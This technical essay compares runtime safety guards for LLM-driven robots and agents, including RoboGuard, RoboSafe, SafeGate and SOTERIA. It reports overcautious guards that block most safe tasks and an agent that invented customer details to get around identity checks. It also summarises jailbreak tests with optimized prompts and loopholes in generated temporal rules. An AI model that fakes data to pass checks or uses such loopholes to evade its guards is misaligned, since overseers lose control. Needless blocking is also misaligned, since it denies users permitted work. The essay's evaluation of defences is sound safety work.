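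*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. If a car brakes for no reason, the car behind may hit it. The engineers first calculate B, the average distance human drivers cover between rear-end collisions, by dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of such collisions. Unintended braking must then occur no more than once per distance B on average. If these events occur independently at a constant rate, the manufacturer must drive about 3B without one to show this with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for a learned guard that misses nothing in a test.

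This test puts an upper bound on the combined risk from all causes, including those nobody has imagined, which no list of rules can do. But it requires the engineers to recognize the harmful event when it happens and to drive under conditions like those customers will meet. An equivalent test for a kitchen robot would also take a long time. To show that the robot starts at most one fire per million errands, the manufacturer would need three million errands without a fire. A hundred robots each running ten errands a day would take more than eight years to complete them.

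Cars have the same difficulty. Betschinske and colleagues report that the required driving distance becomes infeasible for highly automated vehicles. They reviewed ways to reduce the driving, but none could fully replace it. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, reports that the SOTIF standard offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. Koopman and Widen object to the standard's assumption that engineers can make a specification complete enough before the car goes on sale.

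The 2022 edition does allow for some gaps to appear later. Before release, the manufacturer must define a process for monitoring cars in use, and may have to reconsider the risk if a new hazard emerges. Reichenbächer and colleagues mention onboard recorders that capture emergency reactions and unexpected driver takeovers. A household robot could similarly record each time someone grabs its arm or snatches a bowl from the microwave, since a person who intervenes may have noticed a hazard that the rules omit.

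## Guards in which a model writes the rules and a checker enforces them

An engineer who can't list every hazard can add a model's knowledge to the written rules. The resulting hybrid guard combines a formal check with model judgment. In the simplest kind, a program combines the verdicts of two separate guards. In another kind, a model writes rules for the scene in front of the robot, and a program enforces them.

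### Two guards with separate verdicts

Suppose a rule checker misses 10% of hazardous actions and falsely blocks 5% of safe ones, while a VLM reviewer misses 20% and falsely blocks 20%. If either guard can block an action, a hazardous one gets through only when both miss it. Assuming their errors are independent, this happens for 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of hazardous actions. But a safe action must pass both guards, so they block 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24% of safe actions.

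If the robot instead stops only when both guards flag an action, they miss 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28% of hazards and falsely block 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of safe actions.

| Arrangement | Misses | False blocks | Justified share of blocks, if 1% of actions are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Reviewer alone | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Either may veto | 2% | 24% | 4% |
| Both must object | 28% | 1% | 42% |

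In 10,000 actions, 100 of them hazardous, giving the reviewer a veto catches eight more hazards than the checker alone but causes 1,881 more needless interruptions, or about 235 per additional hazard caught. An owner who considers a fire 200 times as bad as an interruption would narrowly reject the veto. Requiring both guards to object would suit that owner even less, because it lets through 18 more hazards than the checker alone and avoids only 22 interruptions per additional hazard.

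The 2% figure also depends on the guards missing different hazards. If the reviewer overlooks everything the checker overlooks, the combined miss rate is 10%, and the reviewer adds only false blocks. In general, for miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses,

combined miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

The square root is 0.12 here, so a correlation of 0.3 raises the combined miss rate from 2% to 5.6%. Some correlation is likely if both guards rely on the same camera, since a fork hidden under the pasta is invisible to both. Testing the guards separately can't reveal this correlation, so the engineer has to run both on the same hazardous cases and count how often they fail together.

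### The model as author of the rules

When a model writes the rules, only the checker judges each action, and it can stop the robot from microwaving an egg only if the model has written a rule that covers eggs. The success rates multiply, as they do with translated rules. If the model writes an adequate rule for 80% of hazards and the robot reads the symbols correctly for 95% of those, the guard catches 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% and misses 24%. If the same model had instead been able to veto actions separately, it would have reduced the checker's miss rate to 2%, assuming independent errors.

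In return, the engineer doesn't have to anticipate the egg, and the planner can't ignore the rule as it could a warning in its prompt. There may also be fewer false blocks, because the model has to specify a definite condition and the robot stops only if that condition is true.

Designs differ in when the model writes its rules, and this determines whether a person can check them.

| Guard | When the model writes rules | When a person could review them |
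|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec with rules by o1 | once, in advance | before the robot starts |
| LogicGuard | after completed runs | before the next run |
| RoboGuard | as the world model changes | rarely in time |
| RoboSafe | before each action | not in time |

Human review can catch crude rules written by a model. Wang and colleagues had o1 write an AgentSpec rule to prevent collisions in driverless cars. The rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five meters. The handwritten rule instead adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. An engineer reading o1's rule would probably have noticed that sudden stops could cause a rear-end collision.

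In LogicGuard, a model reads the trace of a finished run and writes rules of the form "whenever this condition holds, the next action must, or must not, be that one". In tests by Gokhale and colleagues, such rules raised the number of completed household tasks from 47 to 72 out of 100. Most of the rules prevent wasted effort, such as crafting a second wooden pickaxe in Minecraft. If the planner repeatedly proposes actions that break a rule, LogicGuard eventually deletes the rule, so that an overly strict one can't block progress forever. A kitchen guard shouldn't treat safety rules this way, because a planner that proposed microwaving a fork often enough would eventually be allowed to do it.

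### RoboGuard

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed RoboGuard for robots that may receive malicious instructions. It works in five steps:

1. **General rules.** A designer writes a few rules in English and describes the robot's abilities. In the tests, the rules were to respect privacy, to avoid physically harming anyone, and to stay out of potentially hazardous areas.
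2. **World model.** As the robot moves around, it builds a graph of the regions it can drive to and the objects it can reach from each one.
3. **Rule writing.** A language model separate from the planner receives the general rules, the robot's description and the current graph. It reasons step by step about how each rule applies to the scene and writes the result in LTL. A program joins the formulas with "and".
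4. **Automaton check.** The program converts the joined formula into an automaton, which reads the planner's proposed actions in order.
5. **Fallback.** If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. If not, RoboGuard discards the plan and keeps only the safety formula, which the robot can often satisfy by doing nothing.

The general rule about harm doesn't mention any particular person or place. When the robot adds a person to its world model, the rule-writing model can turn the general rule into a formula that forbids driving into the region where that person is standing. In one test, the robot was told to find someone and collide with them. RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore while the robot's world model was empty, then wrote the relevant rule once the robot detected a person.

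The rule-writing model never receives the user's request, so a deceptive request can't cause it to relax a rule. But without the request, the model has to consider everything the robot might do with everything in the room. In a kitchen with 40 objects and five appliances, that already means 200 object-appliance pairs. If someone asked for lunch and the world model recorded a bowl on the counter with a fork in it, a separate reviewer would have to judge only the step "put the bowl in the microwave".

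The wording of the rule also matters. "Never put this bowl in the microwave" prevents the fire but blocks a plan that removes the fork first. "Don't put this bowl in the microwave until the fork is out" allows that plan. Both are valid formulas, and the automaton will enforce whichever one the model writes.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard provides a plan that satisfies the safety formula, whatever the planner proposes. They add that safety therefore depends on how well the formula matches the designer's idea of safety. The theorem requires that at least one plan can satisfy the formula, and none can if the model's formulas for two general rules contradict each other.

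### The doorway rule

One of RoboGuard's rules for a doorway amounts to "if you go there, eventually leave". Like the open-ended burner rule, it sets no deadline, so a monitor can't enforce it.

RoboGuard can do slightly better because it checks a finite plan. It rejects a plan that ends in the doorway because the automaton finishes in a non-accepting state. But a plan to enter the doorway, take twenty photographs and then leave would pass, even if people needed to get out during a fire.

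The robot may also never leave the doorway, because a language-model planner often revises its plan after each action. If every new plan has the robot leave at the end, but the planner replaces it before the robot gets that far, each plan passes the check and the robot stays where it is. The published algorithm also restarts the automaton from its initial state for each new plan. If the robot is already in the doorway and its next plan is just to wait, the automaton has no record that the robot still has to leave.

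The symbols could cause another problem. In RoboGuard they stand for actions, such as driving to a region, and not for the robot's position. If the model writes the rule as

G (*go to doorway* → F ¬*go to doorway*),

then taking a photograph counts as leaving, because at that step the robot isn't performing the action "go to doorway".

A better rule would require the robot, after entering the doorway, to drive to another region as its next action. This rule sets a deadline of one action, and a violation is visible in the trace. The engineer would also need a limit in seconds to guard against a robot that stalls between actions.

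### RoboGuard's tests

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. They phrased each task in ten ways and ran each phrasing in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per prompting method. GPT-4o served as both the planner and the rule-writing model.

| Prompts | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
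|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Requests in a fixed misleading template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Requests that a program optimized against the planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Requests optimized with full knowledge of RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |

The planner refused nearly all the plain requests by itself, so RoboGuard's main benefit was against adversarial prompts. It kept most of that benefit even when the attacker could see its formulas and world model.

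On a real wheeled robot, the optimized prompts succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. Zero successes in 35 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. RoboGuard blocked none of the ten safe tasks in either setting, but if those ten are treated as independent cases, the true false-block rate could still be as high as 26%.

Because the automaton enforces its formula exactly, Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the rule-writing model. The model sometimes failed on rules about timing or on subtle facts, such as that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the office-building scenes, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%. Also making its output more random raised the share to 25.7%, although the same randomness had no effect on the version that reasoned.

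The tests show that a model can apply three general principles to scenes nobody described in advance. They are weaker evidence about how a model would do in a kitchen, because the harmful tasks tested fit the principles closely. "Don't harm anyone" clearly forbids driving into a person, but deriving a rule about a sealed plastic tub from it takes more knowledge.

### RoboSafe's conditions in code

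*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that writes new rules before every action and, unlike RoboGuard, considers the action itself. A VLM first lists the visible objects and their relevant properties, such as whether they are sharp. The guard then searches a memory of earlier cases, each of which contains a scene, an action, an explanation of the danger and a condition in computer code. It ranks the cases by the score

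S = ω · [λ · (similarity of the actions) + (1 − λ) · (similarity of the contexts)],

where λ is 0.6, and ω gives extra weight to whichever label, "benign" or "risky", is rarer in the memory.

Suppose the robot proposes to switch on the microwave. An earlier case about a microwave in a different kitchen has an action similarity of 0.9 and a context similarity of 0.5, so it scores 0.74 before weighting. A case about pouring water in the robot's current kitchen, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.9, scores 0.54, so the microwave case correctly ranks higher.

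Using the three best matches as examples, the VLM describes the possible dangers of the proposed action and writes conditions to test for them. One condition might be "the action is switching on the microwave, and an object inside is metal". A Python interpreter evaluates the conditions, and the guard blocks the action if any of them is true.

Any one condition can block the action, so false blocks add up, as they do when two guards each have a veto. If the VLM writes five conditions and each wrongly blocks 5% of safe actions, the guard blocks about 23% of safe actions, assuming the errors are independent.

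The guard also adds new cases to its memory if their code runs without errors. This check keeps out broken code but not bad rules. A condition that forbids all pouring would pass, and the guard could later retrieve it as an example when someone asks the robot to water the plants.

### Three temporal predicates

At the start of a task, RoboSafe's VLM also reads the instruction and derives rules about the order and timing of actions, because a condition on the current scene can't catch a failure to turn off a burner. These rules have three types, which the paper calls temporal predicates.

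| Type | Requirement | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | one action must come before another | take the fork out before switching on the microwave |
| Obligation | one action must follow another within a set number of steps | switch the stove off within two steps of switching it on |
| Adjacency | one action must follow another immediately | close the tap directly after filling the cup |

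An engineer could express all three in LTL. The obligation type is the deadline rule with an adjustable limit. All three are safety properties, which is an advantage over RoboGuard's doorway rule.

When the robot is about to break one of these rules, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then resumes the original plan. For example, if the robot is about to slice an apple with the stove on, RoboSafe can have it switch the stove off first. But RoboSafe has no model of the kitchen from which to compute a shield, so it may intervene too late for the robot to get back to the stove.

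The VLM also writes the rules from the instruction, so they can leave out hazards that the instruction doesn't suggest. If a person lights the stove while the robot is making a salad, the VLM may not have written a rule about the stove.

*RoboSafe* attributes its guard's resistance to adversarial prompts to reasoning from observations and past actions, independently of the prompt. The guard is only partly independent, because its temporal rules come from the instruction, which is also part of the memory search. RoboGuard's rule-writing model is better isolated from the prompt.

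### RoboSafe, AgentSpec and ThinkSafe

The paper compares RoboSafe with other guards on household tasks from SafeAgentBench. ThinkSafe relies only on a model to judge each action before the robot takes it. GuardAgent, a general guard for software agents, also uses a language model. The table gives averages over three planners, all using GPT-4o in a simulated home.

| Guard | Hazardous plans executed | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks planned safely |
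|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| Safety rules in the planner's prompt | 74.9% | 39.1% | 9.3% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| GuardAgent | 54.2% | 53.9% | 8.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

RoboSafe stopped only slightly more hazards than ThinkSafe, but the robot completed nearly four times as many safe tasks with RoboSafe. Wrongly blocking individual steps can explain a gap this large. If a safe task has five steps and fails after one wrong block, ThinkSafe's completion rate corresponds to blocking about 24% of safe steps, and RoboSafe's to blocking about 1.5%.

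This difference could come from RoboSafe's executable conditions, which require the VLM to name a fact that the program can then check, or from its memory of examples, which ThinkSafe lacks. The paper's ablation studies vary the guard's VLM and the value of λ, so they don't separate the two effects.

Even with RoboSafe, the planners produced a safe plan in only 37% of long tasks and carried one out in 32%. Some of the failures probably come from the planners, which struggled with these tasks without any guard. Adding a safety step, such as switching off the stove, doesn't fix errors elsewhere in the plan.

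AgentSpec's poor result is weak evidence against handwritten rules in general. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues used 12 AgentSpec rules to stop every hazardous task they took from the same benchmark. The rules in the RoboSafe comparison do not seem to have been written for these hazards. A fairer comparison would give a person the same example hazards as RoboSafe and an afternoon to write rules for them.

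RoboSafe, by contrast, started with eight example hazards from a separate training portion of SafeAgentBench, but hazards within one benchmark tend to resemble each other. The examples can't explain the whole result, because GuardAgent also received eight and still let more than half of the hazardous plans through. The researchers also appear to have chosen the VLM and λ by their results on the test tasks, which makes the final figures somewhat too favorable.

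RoboSafe's models are old by now. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write its conditions, and a current model would probably write better ones. A current planner would also refuse more of the hazardous instructions without help, leaving fewer for any guard to block. Outside simulation, the paper reports two demonstrations with a small robot arm, in which the guard stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden cube on a figure lying below.

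### An independent test of RoboSafe

A different group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), found in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* that RoboSafe blocked most safe tasks. They attached six guards in turn to the same simulated robot. They used 300 hazardous and 300 safe tasks from SafeAgentBench and rewrote the hazardous ones with five kinds of adversarial prompt. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the planner.

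| Guard | Hazardous outcomes | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks completed | Guard's own time per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | none | 64.8% | none |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | close to zero |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 22.8 seconds |

RoboSafe again prevented most of the harm. With RoboGuard, 23.9% of the hazardous tasks still ended in harm, about half the rate without a guard. But RoboSafe intervened in 92.8% of the hazardous tasks and 91.0% of the safe ones, so its interventions gave almost no information about which tasks were dangerous. AgentSpec intervened in only 19.5% of the hazardous tasks, but knowing that it had intervened multiplied the odds that a task was hazardous by nearly six.

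The researchers attribute RoboSafe's false blocks to generated conditions that were too sensitive. Differences in setup may also have contributed. They ran RoboSafe on text and the simulator's state, whereas the original also used camera images. Their planner was also weaker, completing 65% of safe tasks without a guard, compared with 96% in RoboSafe's own test. An engineer installing RoboSafe on a new robot should therefore not expect to keep 89% of safe tasks without considerable adjustment.

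The delay also differs greatly between the two tests. *RoboSafe* reports 0.15 seconds for checking and carrying out an action, compared with 0.13 seconds without a guard. The extra 0.02 seconds is too short for a typical VLM call, so the figure probably excludes the time the VLM needs to write the conditions. A guard that adds 23 seconds to a household task may be tolerable for tidying a shelf but not for preventing collisions.

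In both tests, about three-quarters of the harm that occurred without a guard still occurred with AgentSpec's rules.

### Guarantees under a generated rule

A checker enforces a generated formula as strictly as a handwritten one. If the robot reads every symbol correctly, any plan that passes RoboGuard's check satisfies the formula, even if the planner is faulty or someone has manipulated it. RoboSafe makes the narrower guarantee that no action goes ahead while one of its generated conditions is true. Both guarantees cover only compliance with the generated rules, so a dangerous plan can still pass if the model leaves a hazard out of them.

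An engineer can test a fixed metal rule once and then rely on it in every kitchen where the robot can recognize metal. A generated rule is less dependable because the model writes it again for each scene and may omit it the next time. In RoboGuard's tests, the optimized prompts produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without the guard and 2.3% with it. As a rough estimate, this suggests that the generated rules were inadequate in about 2.5% of the cases where they were needed. If a kitchen guard failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one unprotected hazard would pass 50% after 28 hazardous scenes. The failures would probably cluster in difficult cases, such as the hammer, so some homes would have many and others none.

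The generated rule leaves a much more useful record than a reviewer that only answers "looks safe". After a fire, an engineer can read the formula that was in force and compare it with the world model. If the formula forbade metal, the camera or the world model must have missed the fork. If it didn't mention metal, the rule-writing model was at fault.

For the most serious hazards, the engineer can keep the stronger guarantee by writing those rules by hand and joining them to the generated ones:

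φ = φ_fixed ∧ φ_generated.

Every trace that satisfies φ also satisfies φ_fixed, so the model can add restrictions to φ_fixed but can't remove any. The handwritten metal rule still applies if the model omits the fork, and any rule the model writes for the egg gives the robot a protection that the engineer never considered.

The model can still write a rule that conflicts with the fixed ones and leaves the robot with no permitted action. The guard then needs an order of priority, and it seems sensible to drop the generated rules first, since nobody has reviewed them. LogicGuard does something similar when its rules together forbid every action. It falls back on a minimal handwritten set, and the model later revises the rules that caused the deadlock.

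## Unlisted hazards, missing information and what follows a block

A guard that can only allow or refuse an action handles missing facts badly. If someone asks for "the bottle" and the robot doesn't know what is in it, RoboGuard must either let the plan through or discard it. SafeGate, which Obi and colleagues designed to screen requests before planning starts, can also defer and ask a person. It also defers to a person when its language model flags a hazard that no written rule covers.

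### SafeGate's six stages

1. **Hazard analysis.** A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, the known facts about the person, and the robot's abilities. It looks for hazards in the task itself, in doing the task in this room, and in doing it for this person. At each level it considers physical harm, distress or loss of privacy, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and harmful aftereffects, which makes 12 combinations. It estimates how severe each hazard is and whether the robot can prevent it. It also lists missing facts and marks the critical ones.
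2. **Matching.** SafeGate links each hazard to a template, written by a person, that contains formal conditions for preventing it. It then fills in the objects from the command.
3. **Decision.** A program applies fixed rules and authorizes, refuses or defers the command.
4. **Contract.** If the program authorizes the command, it collects the conditions from the matched templates. Invariants must hold at every step, preconditions must hold before particular actions (the paper calls these "guards"), and abort conditions halt the robot if they become true. The planner receives the contract in plain English.
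5. **Plan check.** The program simulates the plan step by step and checks it against the contract. If the planner can't repair a faulty plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate refuses the command.
6. **Monitoring.** While the robot works, the program checks the contract before and after each action and halts the robot at any violation.

The program goes through the decision rules in this order and stops at the first one that applies.

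| Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing can prevent a severe hazard | refuse |
| It is unclear whether the robot can prevent a severe hazard | ask the user |
| A hazard has no template | defer until someone writes one |
| A critical fact is missing | ask the user |
| The model is unsure whether a critical hazard is present | ask the user |
| None of these | authorize |

If the model lists "the egg may burst" and the library has no template for that hazard, the robot doesn't microwave the egg. SafeGate applies a kind of default-deny to hazards instead of actions, so the robot can still heat a new dish if the model lists no hazards for it.

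### The bottle for the person in the bedroom

Obi and colleagues give the example of the command "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom". The robot has no information about the type of bottle or its contents. SafeGate might handle the command as follows.

The model lists two hazards from the command alone, giving someone a harmful drink and dropping glass. The scene description adds a third, a rug on the way to the bedroom. The model has no information about the person, who could be a toddler, so it marks the bottle's contents and the person's age as critical unknowns. All three hazards have templates and the robot can prevent them, so the first rule that applies is the one about missing facts. SafeGate returns the question "Which bottle do you mean, and who is it for?"

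The owner answers, "The water, for my father." SafeGate repeats the hazard analysis with this information, finds no critical unknowns, and authorizes the command with a contract such as this:

| Part of the contract | Condition |
|---|---|
| Invariant | the robot moves slowly whenever it is within a meter of a person |
| Precondition for picking up the bottle | the label says "water" |
| Precondition for letting go | the father is holding the bottle |
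| Abort condition | the bottle is leaking |

The robot learns from the answer what the owner wants, but it still has to find the right bottle. If someone has filled an old water bottle with cleaning fluid, the label is wrong and the contract doesn't help.

### The test with 230 commands

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 commands for assistance, navigation and manipulation. They compared SafeGate with RoboGuard and with SELP, a planner that derives constraints from the wording of the command. All three used GPT-4o. They also prompted GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to authorize, refuse or defer each command directly.

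| Guard | Unsafe commands authorized | Safe commands authorized | Safe commands deferred | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0% | 12.0% | 79.5% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26.0% | 85.5% | cannot defer | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39.0% | 74.7% | cannot defer | cannot defer |

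SafeGate's templates and rules made GPT-4o more useful but no safer in this test. Neither SafeGate nor GPT-4o alone authorized any unsafe commands, but GPT-4o alone stopped 40 of the 83 safe commands, while SafeGate stopped six. If 1% of commands were hazardous, about 12% of SafeGate's blocks would be justified, compared with 2% of GPT-4o's.

There were 100 unsafe commands, so a result of zero is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3%.

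SafeGate did much worse on the ambiguous commands, for which the benchmark's correct answer is to ask a question. The percentages correspond to 46 such commands, of which SafeGate asked about 13 and GPT-4o asked about 42. SafeGate's rules require a question whenever the model marks a missing fact as critical, so for the other 33 commands, either the model marked no missing fact as critical or SafeGate refused the command outright. Obi and colleagues argue that SafeGate could resolve some of these commands by reasoning, but they don't report how many of the 33 it authorized. If it authorized most of them, it often acted on a guess, and an owner with small children might prefer GPT-4o despite its needless questions.

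### RoboGuard's two sets of results

Obi and colleagues also built 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator. RoboGuard let 28 of them through, but at most 5.2% of attacks succeeded against it in the tests by Ravichandran and colleagues. Several differences between the tests probably contributed to this gap.

The most important difference is the kind of hazard. Ravichandran and colleagues' malicious tasks closely fit RoboGuard's general rules. In the simulator, the danger came from a combination of harmless things, a missing fact, or the state in which the robot left the room. RoboGuard can't turn "Don't harm anyone" into a useful formula about a bottle if the world model records only "bottle". In ten of the scenarios, the right response was to ask, which RoboGuard can't do.

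The two groups also measured different things. Ravichandran and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the planner produced a harmful plan and RoboGuard let it through, whereas Obi and colleagues recorded whether each guard authorized the command. Obi and colleagues also describe RoboGuard's rules as written in advance, but RoboGuard's model generates new ones from the robot's world model, so they may have tested a simplified version.

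The results for safe tasks are compatible. RoboGuard allowed all ten in its designers' test, but ten tasks are too few to rule out the 74.7% rate that Obi and colleagues measured. For hazardous tasks, RoboGuard's result in the independent comparison of six guards falls between the two groups' figures.

SafeGate blocked all 30 simulated scenarios. However, every scenario was hazardous, so a guard that refused all commands would have done equally well.

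### Hazards that the model never lists

Obi and colleagues wrote both SafeGate's first templates and the commands used to test it, so the test hazards may resemble the ones they had in mind when they wrote the templates. An unfamiliar kitchen would probably present more hazards that no template covers. Their trials on a real robot gave only qualitative results.

The models are also old, and a current one would probably detect more. But it might be nearly as cautious, since the best models Cui and colleagues tested in 2026 restricted more than 40% of safe tasks shown in single images.

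SafeGate's main weakness would remain with any model. If the model doesn't list a hazard, SafeGate has nothing to match and no reason to defer, so it authorizes the command, even if the library contains a template for that hazard. Suppose an engineer has written a template about metal in microwaves, but the model overlooks a fork inside one. The template never becomes part of the contract, and the robot switches the microwave on. An ordinary precondition would have blocked the command if the world model had recorded the fork. An engineer could fix this for the most severe hazards by adding their templates to every contract, whether or not the model lists them.

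A more thorough model would also cause more deferrals, because even a minor hazard stops the command if it has no template. If the model lists 12 hazards for each command and each hazard has a 2% chance of lacking a template, SafeGate defers about 22% of commands (1 − 0.98¹²) for this reason alone.

SafeGate asks the user to create a template to resolve such a deferral; answering a question isn't enough. That is a lot to ask of a user, who might write a poor template just to get the robot moving. It would be better to report the hazard to the manufacturer and let the user cook the egg themselves, preferably by boiling it instead of microwaving it.

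### When halting is unsafe

After SafeGate's monitor halts the robot, the monitor rejects all further actions. This prevents the planner from overriding a violation, but it assumes that a motionless robot is safe.

| The robot is | If it freezes | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| standing empty-handed with the stove off | nothing happens | none needed |
| carrying a hot pan past a child | the child can walk into the pan | put the pan on a cold burner |
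| pouring boiling water into a cup | the water keeps flowing | tilt the kettle upright |
| on its way to switch off a burner | the burner stays on | finish the trip |

A resting state is one in which the robot can remain indefinitely without creating a danger, such as standing empty-handed with the stove off. A guard can require that, after each action, the robot still has a safe way to reach a resting state. A shield can compute this the same way it computes whether the robot can get back to the burner in time. Holding a hot pan is not a resting state, so the robot may lift the pan only if it can reach a free, heatproof surface.

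*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) applies a similar idea to robots whose perception may fail. The robot always keeps a feasible plan for reaching a set of states where it can stay safe without full knowledge of its surroundings. In simulation, the monitor sometimes triggered this plan when the robot would have stayed within its constraints anyway. The method cannot return the robot to normal operation. A kitchen robot with the same limitation would put the pan down after a false alarm and leave the lunch unfinished.

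### Fallback actions

A robot holding a hot pan has little time to work out where to put it. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) have the robot prepare its fallbacks before anything goes wrong. On a real drone, a vision-language model took 5.82 seconds on average to mark possible landing places on roofs, and another model took 4 to 16 seconds to list possible dangers, such as high temperatures. When a monitor raised the alarm, the drone needed only 0.011 seconds to check an area for these dangers and 1.28 seconds to plan a path.

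The VLM sometimes marked places near people or cars. To avoid such places, a program compares a description of each place's surroundings with the list of dangers. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, this check had a balanced accuracy of 90% with one text-comparison model but only 66% and 73% with two others. A slower reasoning model that judged the same descriptions directly reached 87%. An engineer would therefore have to test the text-comparison model for each setting.

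Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose four responses for moments when none of the robot's candidate movements passes its safety check:

1. Brake.
2. Reverse the latest movements until an allowed movement is available again.
3. Search for a new plan among more candidates.
4. Ask a person to take over by remote control.

The robot is supposed to try these in order until one succeeds. If it followed that rule literally, it would never get past braking, which the paper assumes is always available, so presumably it should brake and then continue down the list. Reversing works for a pan the robot has just lifted, if the burner underneath is off, but it can't undo pouring.

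Zhong and colleagues also want developers to report how often a robot uses each response, alongside its collision rate. This is a good idea because a robot can avoid collisions by stopping constantly.

The main responses to a block differ in speed and in how they fail.

| Response | Time needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared fallback | about a second | someone has put a tea towel on the chosen surface |
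| New plan from a language model | usually several seconds or more | the planner proposes another unsafe route |
| Handover to a person | seconds to many minutes | nobody answers, or the person approves without looking |

A sensible robot would combine them. It would put the pan down at once, then look for a new plan. If it couldn't find one, it would ask the owner.

### The verifier tax

Replanning helps only if the planner finds a safe alternative. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software agents in 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents had to change airline bookings or handle retail orders while following rules such as checking the customer's identity.

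In some runs the agent acted directly, and in others a verifier checked each action first. If the verifier rejected an action, it explained why and the agent tried again. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, so it relied on model judgment rather than a formal check. After a third rejection in the same turn, the action went through anyway, but this happened in only 28 conversations.

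The table compares agents without a verifier to agents whose verifier also had the company's rules.

| Model and task | Completed safely, without → with verifier | Completed by breaking a rule, without → with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% → 0.0% | 22.7% → 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% → 0.6% | 21.2% → 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% → 4.7% | 28.0% → 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |

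In the study's best-known result, verifiers blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly in most settings. The 94% comes from a single setting, GPT-OSS-20B with retail orders. Sah and colleagues describe it as a share of actions in one place and a share of conversations in another. Under either description, it is hard to reconcile with the runs in that setting, a fifth of which still reached their goal by breaking a rule.

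Without the verifier, the agents completed at most 2.6% of tasks safely, so the verifier did not cause the low rate of safe completion. In retail, GPT-OSS-20B broke the rules mostly by inventing customer details. In one conversation, the customer hesitated to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted the lookup.

Rejections alone seem to have done little harm. Among runs with a verifier, those with a rejection but no technical error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% of those with neither. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, as agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as those without.

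Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax as "Very Low" certainty because it rests on one unreplicated study. The models in that study were also small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters.

### Replanning with a checked plan

Stronger agents do much better when they have a safe plan to return to. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a branching plan before it acts, and a program tries to prove that every branch follows the rules. A monitor then blocks any action that would break a rule. After a block, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan and can choose one.

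They tested this on a newer version of the same airline and retail benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the following shares of tasks without breaking a rule.

| Guard | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 46.5% |
| AgentSpec rules | 56.0% | 37.7% |
| SOTERIA | 88.0% | 90.4% |

The AgentSpec rules, which came without such a plan, made little difference on airline tasks and may have hurt performance on retail tasks. SOTERIA's improvement is far too large to be due to chance. SOTERIA did less well on long computer tasks, where the same model completed 18.6%, compared with 11.6% for the best alternative.

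SOTERIA recorded no violations in any test, but He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules it enforces. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. On the airline and retail tasks, SOTERIA roughly doubled the cost per task with this model.

A robot can replan most easily before it moves. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a program to check a robot's draft plans while the language model is still reasoning. If a draft breaks a constraint, the program reports the failed step to the model, and if the violations persist, it makes the model start a new plan. The program keeps the first draft that passes, because the model might otherwise replace it with a worse one.

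### From software agents to robots

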